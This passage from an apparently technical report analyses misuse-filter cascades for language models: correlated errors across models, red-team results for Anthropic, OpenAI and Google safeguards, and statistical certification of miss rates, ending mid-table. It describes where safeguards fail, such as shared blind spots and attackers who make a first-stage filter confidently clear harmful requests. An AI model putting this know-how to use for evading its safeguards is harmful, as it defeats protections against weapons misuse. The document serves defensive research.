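Models' errors are even more correlated in forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, and was 0.78 after removing questions whose answers had probably leaked into the training data.

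Part of the 0.77 correlation arises because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Two forecasters who always answer 50% would have perfectly correlated errors, although neither has made an avoidable mistake. Some of the correlation is therefore bad luck that any forecaster would share. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but comparing these with 0.77 is fair only if they include a similar amount of shared luck.

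*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared many more models, using their answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards.

| | First leaderboard | Second leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer when both models err | 60% | 42.3% |
| Expected from random wrong answers | 33% | 12.7% |

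Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Mistakes in the answer key might explain part of the link with accuracy, because where the key is wrong, two models that both give the true answer would both be marked wrong.

These percentages don't apply to filters that can only block or clear. If two such filters are both wrong about a harmful request, both have cleared it, so they always agree. The percentages also don't measure how often both are wrong, which is what an operator needs to know. In a third, more relevant test by Kim and colleagues, twenty models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, and their ratings were compared with human ones. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between errors was about 0.65. Any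 mistakes in the human ratings would raise that figure.

Kim and colleagues also had a language model grade other models. The grader overrated models that were less accurate than itself, because it accepted a wrong answer whenever it would have given the same one. If an operator uses a language model to label a test set for misuse filters, the filters' measured accuracy could be too high for the same reason.

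Correlated errors can make a majority vote less accurate than its best member. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. The models averaged about 75% correct, and the best scored 90.5%. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right at least 98% of the time, but the actual vote scored 84.3%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

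All 15 models failed on five of the questions, probably because of faults or oddities in the questions themselves, according to Manrique and colleagues. The right answer to two of them was "both" or "none". Another referred to a document that the models didn't have, one was ambiguous and one depended on a contested doctrine. A question about a 2024 court ruling, which only one model got right, is a better example of a gap in training data. The ruling was too recent for the models to have learned about it, much as a filter can't have learned a jailbreak that appeared after its developers collected the data.

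None of these studies isolates training data as the cause of correlated errors. Spiro suggests overlapping data, similar training from human feedback and similar architectures as possible causes, but doesn't separate their effects. Fortuna and Bertalanič say the problems themselves or errors in the answer key could also be responsible, although removing the 5.5% of problems with suspect answers made little difference. They also found no clear sign that models from the same family had more correlated errors, but Kim and colleagues found more agreement between models with the same architecture.

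### Experiments that change what models share

In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) come closer to isolating the effect of data. They trained pairs of models with the same architecture, task and amount of data, and varied the share of training examples each pair had in common from none to all. As the overlap grew, the models' internal representations usually became more similar. This happened in image classifiers and small language models, on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of test data, with a few exceptions in a small image-generating model.

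Li and colleagues then kept the images the same and varied the labels. Each image showed a coloured shape and a digit. One model might learn to name the shape and the other the digit, or both might learn to name everything. The more the labels had in common, the more similar the models' representations became. This suggests that a shared labelling policy could make filters more alike, apart from any effect of shared text.

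These experiments measured representations rather than errors, but *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features* (2023) provides evidence that the two are related. Among image classifiers with different architectures trained on the same standard dataset, pairs that had learned more of the same features generally made more of the same errors. However, having few features in common didn't guarantee that a pair would share few errors.

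Bommasani and colleagues measured joint failures by dividing the observed rate at which all models failed the same person by the rate expected if failures were independent. On three datasets used to study fairness, sharing training data reliably raised this ratio. The ratio is useful for comparing systems, but it can be large even when joint failures are rare. Two filters that each miss 1% of harmful requests and always miss the same ones would have a ratio of 100, while two that each miss 20% could have a ratio of at most 5.

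*No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) studied 82 image models, comparing a standard classifier with models that differed from it in increasingly basic ways, to see which differences made errors less alike. The errors overlapped most when only the random starting point changed, less when the training settings changed, then the architecture, then the training objective, and least when the dataset changed. In the main comparison, all the models were 74% to 78% accurate, so differences in accuracy can't explain much of the pattern. But the models with the least overlap tended to have both a different dataset and a different objective, so the effect of the data alone is unclear.

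The standard classifier was 76.5% accurate, and ALIGN, which was trained on a different dataset with a different objective, was 75.5% accurate. Averaging their outputs raised accuracy to 83.4%. In a similar pair, the standard classifier did better on images of nature, while CLIP did better on images of human-made things. An operator would want two filters to differ in this way, but the image classification results show only that such a difference is possible.

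### A filter with different inputs

Cunningham and colleagues provide the closest evidence on misuse filters. They compared three filters that judged whole exchanges about weapons. Two were external classifiers, which are separate language models that read the text. They fine-tuned the larger one from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the smaller was about one-third its size. The third filter was a probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, the protected model. They trained the probe on about a quarter of the same data, with labels from the teacher described above.

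The test used about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to jailbreak a model, none of whom had contributed training data. For each pair of filters, Cunningham and colleagues calculated a rank correlation, which measures how similarly two filters order the exchanges from least to most harmful. This correlation was lower between the probe and the Haiku classifier than between the two external classifiers. Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier stopped more attacks than averaging those of the two external classifiers, even though the external pair needed more computation.

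Giving filters different inputs, such as the text and the protected model's activations, can offset at least some of the effect of shared training data. A plausible reason is that an attacker who disguises a request from an external filter still needs the protected model to understand it well enough to give a useful answer. The model's activations may then contain information that the external filter failed to extract from the text.

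The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from less correlated errors. On its own, the probe stopped more attacks than the smaller external classifier and almost as many as the Haiku classifier, so it would probably have been the better partner even if its errors had been equally correlated. Cunningham and colleagues also chose the weights for each average on the test data, which can exaggerate the benefit, though equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier. Finally, the rank correlation includes exchanges that every filter handles correctly, so it could fall without any change in how often two filters miss the same attack.

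The probe also flagged more harmless scientific questions than the external classifiers, even though all three had a false refusal rate of 0.1% on a general set of conversations. Under a veto rule, the probe's false refusals would add to those from the other filters.

### What it costs to make filters different

The most direct remedy for shared data is to train each filter on its own sample. Cohen and colleagues show that if one filter fails on a particular request with probability q, k filters trained on independent samples all fail on it with probability qᵏ. But this takes k times as much data. If the total is fixed, each filter gets less data and will usually be less accurate.

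Splitting the training data among filters doesn't help with a disguise that is missing from all of it. In the earlier example, the probability that the disguise is missing is about 0.7%, both for five separate samples of 100,000 requests taken together and for one combined sample of 500,000. If the combined sample contains just one example of the disguise, every filter can learn from it, whereas after a split only one filter can. That might be enough under a veto rule, but in an average the other four filters could outweigh it.

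Splitting the training data may still reduce joint errors of other kinds. Cohen and colleagues discuss a 2024 result that compares two models trained on separate halves of a dataset with one model trained on all of it. In the worst case, the two models are both wrong on the same input less often than the single model is wrong, by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the amount of data. The result assumes correct labels, and it covers what a veto rule would miss but not the extra false refusals. Results for averages are less encouraging. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which neural networks trained on subsets of the data were no more accurate together than one network trained on all of it.

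The variance formula shows how much accuracy each filter could lose before training on separate data stopped helping. Suppose that separate data lowers the correlation among five filters from 0.6 to 0.3. The variance of their average then falls from 0.68 to 0.44 of a single filter's variance. Each filter's own variance could rise by about 55% before the average became worse than it was with shared data. If scores are normally distributed, each filter's miss rate could rise from 5% to about 9.3%. If separate data lowered the correlation only to 0.5, the miss rate could rise to about 6.1%.

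Even training on separate samples may not lower the correlation between filters' errors much if the samples come from the same source. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which face-recognition models trained on separate sets of faces still learned similar representations. Two companies that generate their own examples from the same policy, or collect them from the same forums, could end up with similar filters.

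Filters retrained with new random seeds can each still learn from all the data. Cohen and colleagues explain that retraining helps when a failure depends on randomness in training, because another run may get the same request right. It does little when the data are misleading or incomplete, since most runs will fail in the same way. The image models that differed only in their random starting point had the most similar errors, so new seeds alone are probably a weak remedy.

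Using different labellers for each filter can prevent the filters from learning the same labelling mistakes, but it can't add examples that nobody collected. The labellers may also apply different standards. If one group labels a detailed question about explosives as harmful and another labels it as harmless, the two filters will disagree for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Under a veto rule, the stricter standard would always apply, which could increase false refusals. Giving both groups the same detailed policy would make their labels more consistent, but any omission in the policy would then affect both filters.

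Developers can also train for diversity directly, for instance by penalising a filter for agreeing with the others. This can backfire because a filter can become less like the others by making mistakes on easy requests. Fortuna and Bertalanič saw a related problem when they made their language models' answers more random. The spread of answers within a team grew more than fourfold, but the team's error changed by at most about 1%.

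A safer approach is to train several candidates and choose among them by how well they work together. Turkmen and colleagues show why similarity between answers is a poor guide for this. When a model's chance of error doesn't depend on the true label, the information gained by adding it to a group is

information in its own answers − overlap with the group's answers + overlap with the group's errors

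The last term has a plus sign because a known pattern of shared errors can help a combining rule identify the correct answer. A penalty on similar answers leaves this term out. Misuse filters usually miss and falsely refuse requests at different rates, so the formula needs a further correction. An operator with enough labelled requests could avoid this calculation by measuring the joint error rates of each combination, as Abdelzaher and colleagues did for hazard detection.

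## Cascades that have been built and tested

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each published accounts of filters they built to guard their models. Anthropic's account is the most useful here because red-teamers (people who attack a system to report its weaknesses) tested four versions of the same system as its developers rebuilt it.

### Four versions of Constitutional Classifiers

The first version combined an input filter and an output filter under the veto rule. Each filter saw only one side of the exchange. The output filter read the answer as the model wrote it and updated its score after every token (a word or part of a word). In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained filters of this kind to block information about chemical weapons and tested them on jailbreaks held out of the training data. The guarded model refused over 95% of these jailbreaks, compared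 with 14% without the filters. The filters added 23.7% to the computation and raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

An earlier prototype showed that a chain can fail even when its filters work. A software fault let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output filter had flagged an answer. Because of this fault, one red-teamer's report seemed to describe a jailbreak that worked on every target question.

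Cunningham and colleagues later found harmful exchanges in which neither the request nor the answer looked harmful on its own. Two filters that each read only one side both miss such exchanges, and no rule for combining their verdicts can fix this. The second version therefore replaced both filters with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer in the context of the request. This classifier was the old input filter, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 3.5, with no special training for the new task. The change increased compute by 50%, because a larger model now read the answers.

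The third version was a cascade of two exchange classifiers. The fourth, which Cunningham and colleagues call production-grade, put a probe in front of a single exchange classifier.

| Version | Relative cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
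| One exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets harmful answers to more than five of eight target questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counts if its rubric score is at least half that of an unguarded model's answer.

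Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, describes the final refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop, measured from the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. Compared with the rebuilt first version in the table, which refused 0.073% of traffic, the drop is about a third. The final system refused more traffic than either of the two versions before it.

### Why the first stage never blocks alone

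The two-stage cascade uses the two external classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues compared with their probe. The small one reads every exchange and either clears it or passes it to the larger one, and only the larger one can block it. This is the screen-and-confirm rule, so the cascade misses every harmful exchange that the small classifier clears and any that the larger one fails to block.

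Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold so that the small classifier flagged the vast majority of attacks in their internal red-team data. At that threshold, it also flagged about 10% of ordinary traffic. That would be far too high as a refusal rate, but a false alarm at this stage only leads to some extra computation.

The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, but most of that saving came from replacing the old classifier with a newer one and from other engineering improvements. Those changes alone would have cut compute by a factor of three, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade. The small classifier limited the saving because it had to read everything, and it accounted for about 77% of the total compute.

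A probe avoids most of this computation because it reuses activations that the protected model produces anyway. In an example with open models, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate language model.

The probe built by Cunningham and colleagues scores every token, and a single flag stops the answer. To keep one stray high score from stopping a harmless exchange, they train the probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens. The training labels apply only to whole exchanges, so ordinary training would push the probe to flag the harmless paragraphs that may open a harmful exchange. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight each position in the training loss by the harm score the probe currently gives it. This penalizes the probe only slightly for giving a harmless opening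 a low score, but heavily for a confident alarm in an exchange that never becomes harmful.

In the production system, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score combines the two filters' logits (the logarithms of the odds they assign to harm):

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

Suppose the system blocks when this score is above 0, a threshold invented for this example. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −2, the final score is 0.2 and the system blocks the exchange, although the classifier alone would have cleared it. If the probe gives 1 and the classifier still gives −2, the final score is −0.35 and the system clears the exchange. The probe can't block anything until the classifier has scored it, but a high enough probe score can override the classifier. A strict screen-and-confirm rule would block only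 if both flagged the exchange.

Cunningham and colleagues measured the system's escalation and refusal rates in December 2025 on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used a shadow deployment, which records a filter's verdicts without acting on them. The overall refusal rate was 0.05%, so the system would have blocked about one in 110 of the exchanges that the probe escalated. If one request in 10,000 were harmful and the system caught them all, four out of five refusals would be mistakes.

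### What the red-team figures can support

The cascade and the single exchange classifier had almost the same vulnerability and refusal rates, but the cascade used far less compute, which is an impressive engineering result. This doesn't show that the cascade was safer than its best member, the newer Haiku 4.5 classifier, because red-teamers never tested that classifier alone. At the same threshold, it would have missed no more than the cascade did, though it would have refused more harmless requests.

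The production system had the lowest rate of all, but that rate rests on a single vulnerability. If its true rate had been the same as the two-stage cascade's, red-teamers making 198,000 attempts would still have found one vulnerability or none about 48% of the time. Even at the rate of the original pair of filters, they would have done so about 12% of the time. (Both figures assume that each query has the same small chance of success, which is a simplification.)

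The tests also changed between versions. The first system guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two guarded Claude Opus 4, and the last guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the two cascades, Anthropic replaced four of the eight target questions, gave red-teamers sample questions with their scoring rubrics, and raised the largest reward to $35,000. The extra help and money probably made attacks easier to find, while the new questions could have made them easier or harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the guarded model matters little because the filters provide most of the protection. They may be right, but the filters' base models, the questions and the rewards also changed, so nobody can credit the improvement to cascading alone.

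The counts also depend on who searches for attacks. In the bounty programme, no single attack on the two-stage cascade drew detailed answers to all eight questions. Experts outside the programme found such attacks, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

### Probes tested on fixed attacks

Testing on a fixed set of attacks is less informative about determined attackers, but it allows a fairer comparison between filters. Cunningham and colleagues reused the jailbreak attempts from their comparison of the probe with the external classifiers, and again set every system to a false refusal rate of 0.1%. A cascade of the probe and the Haiku classifier stopped more attacks than the Haiku classifier alone, with about a hundredth of the compute.

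This is the best evidence so far that a misuse cascade can outperform the best filter in it. The gain seems to come from averaging two different kinds of filter, and the cascade keeps it while running the filter that needs more compute on only a few exchanges.

An earlier Anthropic study found a smaller gain without any averaging. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) tried several filters that need little compute as first stages in front of a classifier built from the largest model in the Claude 3 Sonnet family. They trained the filters on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which were requests for help with biological weapons. The test set had about 6,500 harmful prompts, plus harmless ones that included many borderline cases.

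The two best first stages were a probe and a copy of the large model with only its last layer retrained. Either one cut compute by more than a factor of ten with little loss of accuracy. The study measured accuracy as the share of harm caught, averaged on a log scale over false refusal rates from 0.1% to 10%, so it compares systems at equal false refusal rates.

For some settings of the first threshold, the cascade scored slightly higher than the large classifier alone. The screen can only remove flags, but removing false ones lets the operator lower the second threshold and catch more harmful prompts. Suppose the large classifier catches 90% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. A weak screen clears half of those false alarms but also some correct flags, so the cascade catches 89% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. The operator can then lower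 the second threshold until the cascade again wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts. The cascade does better than the large classifier alone if this catches more than one additional percentage point of harmful prompts. This gain requires a screen that is much more likely to clear the large classifier's false alarms than its correct flags. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues attribute their gain to uncorrelated errors of this kind.

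If the first filter's threshold is too high, the advantage disappears and the cascade can do worse than that filter alone, because the system treats everything the filter doesn't pass on as harmless. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues suggest letting the first filter answer "harmless", "harmful" or "unsure" and sending only the unsure cases onward, but they did not test this.

### OpenAI's topic filter and reasoning monitor

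OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a cascade whose first stage is a fast classifier that decides whether content is about biology, not whether it is harmful. If the content is about biology, a reasoning model decides which part of OpenAI's policy on biological threats it falls under and whether the user may see it. The two models check user messages, calls to external tools and final answers in all of the agent's traffic. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI used the same kind of topic filter for GPT-5.

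Recall is the share of target cases that a filter catches. OpenAI reports a recall of 96.0% for the topic filter and 83.8% for the reasoning monitor, but it doesn't publish how much harmful content gets past the two together. Multiplying the two figures would give a combined recall of 80.4% if the errors were independent and both figures described the same cases, but the figures describe different cases.

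OpenAI tested the topic filter on content that resembled production traffic and was labelled by a model. The 96.0% is the share of all biology content, harmful or not, that the filter flagged. The test set for the reasoning monitor was deliberately hard, with borderline cases and jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed, and biology experts labelled it by hand.

If the topic filter passes on a share r of harmful content, and the monitor's 83.8% recall holds for all harmful content, overall recall is between r − 16.2% (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of r and 83.8%. The published figures don't determine r, because the 4% of biology content that the filter misses could include much of the harmful content or none of it.

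| Assumption about the topic filter | Its recall on harmful content | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|
| It does equally well on harmful and harmless biology | 96% | 79.8–83.8% |
| 10% of biology content is harmful, and its misses could fall anywhere | 60–100% | 43.8–83.8% |
| At most 4% is harmful, and its misses could fall anywhere | 0–100% | 0–83.8% |

The bottom of these ranges is unlikely for plainly worded requests, since detailed questions about growing a pathogen are easy to recognise as biology, but it is more plausible for disguised ones. The top figure is probably too low for ordinary harmful content, because the monitor's test was so hard. OpenAI could avoid both problems by running both filters on one set of harmful cases and reporting how many got through.

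The system card gives no false refusal rate for the pair either. On its hard test set, about 35% of what the monitor flagged was acceptable content. OpenAI says it accepted such mistakes to catch more harm.

By July 2026, OpenAI was treating all three GPT-5.6 models as High capability in cybersecurity as well as in biology and chemistry (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). OpenAI's rules require models at this level to have safeguards against severe misuse. A topic filter would probably save less work in cybersecurity, where harmful requests look much like everyday questions from programmers and security staff.

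### Google's probe with a middle band

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tests a first-answer cascade with a three-way first stage. The first stage is a probe trained on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The probe abstains on prompts that score in a middle band, and a language model with a fixed instruction judges those.

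The probe they selected and Gemini 2.5 Flash made quite different errors:

| Test prompts | Error counted | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short coding prompts | False refusal | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | False refusal | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Known jailbreaks | Miss | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks spread over several turns | Miss | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks rewritten by a language model | Miss | 42.5% | 20.7% |

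Neither filter is better throughout, and a second opinion helps most in that situation. When the probe deferred about 8% of prompts to Flash, the cascade had a lower overall error than either filter alone. Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade can beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. Deferring too many prompts made the results worse again, presumably because Flash then overturned some of the probe's correct verdicts.

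The uncertainty ranges overlap for most of these comparisons, so the ordering could be due to chance. Kramár and colleagues also average misses and false refusals with fixed weights, counting a false refusal of an ordinary prompt ten times as much as a miss. That weighting suits a service in which harm is rare, but the average doesn't show which system misses less at the same refusal rate.

Google has since deployed misuse probes in public versions of Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed that work.

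### Reviewing answers only in doubtful cases

Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, did make the comparison at equal refusal rates. Jev is a commercial model from TypeSafe AI that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability. In their tiered system, Jev scores each request. A score of 0.9 or more blocks the request, and a score below 0.3 sends it to the protected model, whose answer goes to the user unchecked. For scores in between, the protected model writes an answer and Jev judges that answer without seeing the request.

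The protected model was Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. The 970 test prompts consisted of 720 that their writers had labelled harmful and 250 harmless ones written to look suspicious.

| System | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused | Prompts needing answer review |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 73.2% | 1.2% | none |
| One threshold at 0.5 | 2.4% | 10.8% | none |
| Band from 0.3 to 0.9 | 5.6% | 4.0% | 8.1% |
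| One threshold at 0.765 | 4.6% | 4.0% | none |
| Band from 0.6 to 0.8 | 3.9% | 4.0% | 3.0% |

Compared with a single threshold of 0.5, the original band has more misses but fewer false refusals. Raising the single threshold to 0.765 gives the same false refusal rate as the band, with fewer misses and no second stage. When Cognetti and Krishnamachari retuned the band too, it came out ahead by 0.7 points, or about five prompts out of 720.

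Even that small gain may come from choosing thresholds on the same prompts used to test them. When Cognetti and Krishnamachari chose thresholds on 60% of the prompts and tested on the rest, both systems answered 2.8% of the harmful prompts and refused 14.0% of the harmless ones. The best band on that 60% had zero width, so the second stage never ran.

The second stage in the original system could barely tell harmful cases from harmless ones. It blocked seven of the 36 answers to harmful prompts that it reviewed (19%) and six of the 43 answers to harmless prompts (14%). Some of the answers to harmful prompts that it let through may have been harmless, since the study counted any answer that wasn't a refusal. In a sample of 40 answers that the unfiltered model gave to harmful prompts, six were safe.

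Using one model for both stages probably made the results worse. Jev scored a question about choking an opponent in judo at 0.88 and then scored the answer at 0.80, so the second check repeated the first one's mistake. Judging the answer without the request also discards the context that Anthropic's exchange classifier was designed to use.

### A cascade built for speed

*Improving LLM Reliability Through Hybrid Abstention and Adaptive Detection* (Sharma, Tapas and Patra, 2026) describes a longer chain with four levels. The first level looks for keywords and text patterns, and the second uses small classifiers. The third runs five detectors at once, covering safety, the model's confidence, the limits of its knowledge, suitability for the context, and repetition. An optional fourth level makes slower checks. Each level can clear a request, block it or pass it on. The paper uses "abstain" to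 mean refusing to answer the user, which is a block in this report's terms.

On 1,000 mixed requests, the cascade took 42.78 milliseconds on average, compared with 118.26 for running every detector on every request and 450 for a simulated version of Guardrails AI, an outside product. Sharma, Tapas and Patra say the cascade is faster because about 70% of requests leave at the first level in under a millisecond, but the timings don't quite fit that explanation. The remaining 30% would have to average about 140 milliseconds each, longer than running all the detectors from the start. Their own formula predicts an average of 4.3 milliseconds for the cascade.

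The safety results are even harder to interpret. In its strict mode, the system caught every unsafe prompt in a set of 600, with a precision of 0.50. If half of the prompts were unsafe, a filter that blocked everything would have the same recall and precision. The study reports that adjusting the thresholds to the topic and the user, instead of keeping them fixed, raised precision from 0.75 to 0.95 and recall from 0.80 to 0.98. But it doesn't report error rates for the same detectors with and without the cascade, so readers can't tell whether saving time led to more misses.

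### How the designs compare

| System | What the first stage may do | What happens to cases it passes on | Compared with its best member at equal false refusals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers, separate filters | Block, or let the model answer | The output filter blocks or clears the answer | No |
| Constitutional Classifiers++, two-stage cascade | Clear or escalate | The larger classifier decides | No, red-teamers did not test the larger classifier alone |
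| Constitutional Classifiers++, probe first | Clear or escalate | A weighted average of both scores decides | Yes on fixed attacks, where it did better |
| Cunningham, Peng and colleagues' cascades | Clear or escalate | The largest classifier decides | Yes on fixed attacks, with slight gains at some settings |
| OpenAI's two-tier monitor | Clear or escalate, by topic | The reasoning monitor decides | No |
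| Google's probe and language model | Clear, block or defer | The language model decides | No, only on a weighted error |
| Jev with answer review | Clear, block or ask for review | Jev judges the answer | Yes, with a tiny gain that vanished on new prompts |
| Sharma, Tapas and Patra's cascade | Clear, block or pass on | Later levels decide | No |

All of these systems classify every request without first sending the hardest ones to a person, although OpenAI has staff review suspicious accounts afterwards. The last filter therefore has to classify even the requests that are difficult for every filter, and none of the studies reports its error rate on those requests alone.

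Developers have mostly stopped letting the first stage block requests. This makes sense for a service with millions of harmless requests, because a first-stage filter that can block needs an extremely low false refusal rate, while one that only escalates can be useful even if it escalates a tenth of all traffic by mistake. Three-way designs also let the first stage block obvious misuse, but this saves little computation because such cases are rare in real traffic.

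When researchers held false refusals equal, the clearest gain came from combining a probe on the model's activations with a classifier that reads the text. Asking one model to judge first the request and then the answer gained almost nothing. The theory of dependent errors would predict this pattern, but two or three comparisons are too few to confirm it. All of them also used fixed prompts. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that their gain might disappear if an attacker learns to make the first filter classify a harmful request as harmless with high confidence, because the request would then never reach the stronger filter.

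## Which guarantees can be certified, and what an attacker does to them

The studies above measured error rates on particular sets of prompts. An operator may want a stronger guarantee, such as a miss rate below 0.1% on future requests, with a known chance that the guarantee is wrong. Test data can support such a guarantee if the test cases are a random sample of the harmful requests the system will face.

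### Why independence is tempting

If a system's true miss rate is p, the chance that it misses none of n random harmful cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To certify at 95% confidence that the rate is below p, an operator needs enough cases to bring this chance down to 5%:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For small p this is about 3/p. If the system misses one test case, the operator needs a larger test to support the same claim.

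| Miss rate to rule out | Harmful cases needed with no miss | Harmful cases needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 99 | 157 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

Suppose an operator wants to show that two filters under the veto rule jointly miss less than 0.1% of harmful cases. Testing the pair directly takes 2,995 cases. Testing each filter against a limit of 3% takes 99 cases, or about a fifteenth as many in total. Multiplying the two limits gives a joint miss rate of 0.09%, but only if the filters' misses are independent.

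Multiplying the two filters' certified miss rates is valid only if their misses are independent. Two filters might catch everything except a shared blind spot that covers 1% of harmful requests. Both would pass separate 99-case tests about 14% of the time, or 37% if the operator used the same cases for both. The pair would then miss 1%, eleven times the certified figure. Without assuming independence, the operator can conclude only that the pair misses less than 3%. Even when the misses are independent, the multiplication needs slightly larger tests, because two limits that each hold with 95% confidence are guaranteed to hold together with only 90% confidence. Raising the combined confidence to 95% takes 122 cases per filter.

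Multiplying the two filters' miss rates is always valid if filter 2's rate is measured on the harmful cases that filter 1 misses. But if filter 1 misses 3% of harmful cases, finding 99 of its misses takes about 3,300 harmful cases, so multiplying no longer reduces the number of cases needed.

A test that allows no misses is also hard to pass. A system with a true miss rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would get through 2,995 cases without a miss only 22% of the time. For a 90% chance of passing, its true rate would have to be about 0.0035%.

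Collecting harmful test cases is probably the biggest obstacle. If 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, finding 2,995 harmful requests in a random sample of traffic would mean searching about 30 million requests without relying on the filters under test. Developers instead get harmful test cases from red-teamers, public datasets and language models. Those cases are not a random sample of real misuse, so the 95% confidence applies only to requests like the ones in the test. False refusals are easier to certify because harmless requests are plentiful. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 harmless requests with none blocked.

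### Guarantees that allow any dependence

The simplest valid way to certify a cascade is to treat it as one classifier. The operator fixes every threshold, runs harmful cases through the whole system and counts how many it clears. The calculation is the same as for a single filter, regardless of how many filters the cascade has or how much their errors overlap. But the result no longer applies if the operator changes a threshold or retrains a stage, and test cases used to tune the filters can't be used for certification.

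An operator can also certify each stage separately, which gives a limit for each one. The miss rate of a first-answer cascade is the sum of the shares of harmful cases that each stage clears, so if tests limit each of two stages to 0.05%, the total is at most 0.1%. The tests can also be wrong. By the union bound, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most the sum of their individual chances of being wrong, so to be 95% confident in both limits, the operator needs 97.5% confidence in each. That takes 7,376 harmful cases with no miss, about two and a half times as many as testing the whole cascade, though the same cases can serve for both stages.

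A union bound is much weaker when the filters have been tested only in isolation. It shows that a screen-and-confirm system misses at most the sum of its two filters' miss rates, but it can never show that the system has a lower miss rate than the better filter.

### Calibrating a cascade step by step

Both of these methods start from fixed thresholds. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) gives a procedure that chooses the thresholds and certifies the result together. The procedure is designed for language models that judge which of two texts people would prefer. The judges form a first-answer cascade, where each answers only if its confidence score reaches a threshold.

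The user picks two numbers. The first, α, is the largest acceptable rate of disagreement with people on the cases that the cascade answers. The second, δ, is the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. The procedure then sets the first judge's threshold on a few hundred cases with human labels:

1. Start with a very strict threshold and take the cases on which the judge is at least that confident.
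2. Count how often the judge disagrees with the human label on those cases, and calculate the highest true disagreement rate that is still plausible given that count, using the exact binomial distribution.
3. If this upper bound is at most α, loosen the threshold slightly and repeat.
4. Stop at the first failure and keep the last threshold that passed.

The order matters because an operator who tested 100 thresholds and kept the loosest one that passed would have up to 100 chances to certify a bad threshold by luck. The usual correction divides δ by 100, which makes every test much harder to pass. Testing from strict to loose and stopping at the first failure makes this correction unnecessary. The procedure can certify a bad threshold only if the strictest bad threshold passes its test, and the chance of that is at most δ.

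For a cascade of three judges, the procedure gives each judge a failure chance of δ/3. It sets the first threshold, removes the cases that the first judge would answer, sets the second threshold on the rest, and sets the third on the cases that still remain. By the union bound, the limits on all three judges' disagreement rates hold with probability at least 1 − δ. The cascade's disagreement rate is a weighted average of the judges' rates on the cases they answer, so it can't be higher than the highest of the three.

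The guarantee holds even if the judges' errors are correlated or their confidence scores are miscalibrated. Poor scores only make the cascade abstain more. But the labelled cases and the future cases must be random draws from the same source. The proof also assumes that the cases left over for the second judge are a fresh sample, although the procedure set the first threshold on the same data. A stricter version would use separate cases for each judge.

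Jung and colleagues tested a cascade of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on three datasets, with δ at 10%. They repeated each test 1,000 times, splitting the data at random each time. For comparison, they tested GPT-4 alone, using the loosest threshold that kept its observed disagreement rate below α, with no allowance for sampling error.

| Dataset | Target agreement | Cascade: coverage | Cascade: runs that met the target | GPT-4 with simple threshold: coverage | GPT-4 with simple threshold: runs that met the target |
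|---|---|---|---|---|---|
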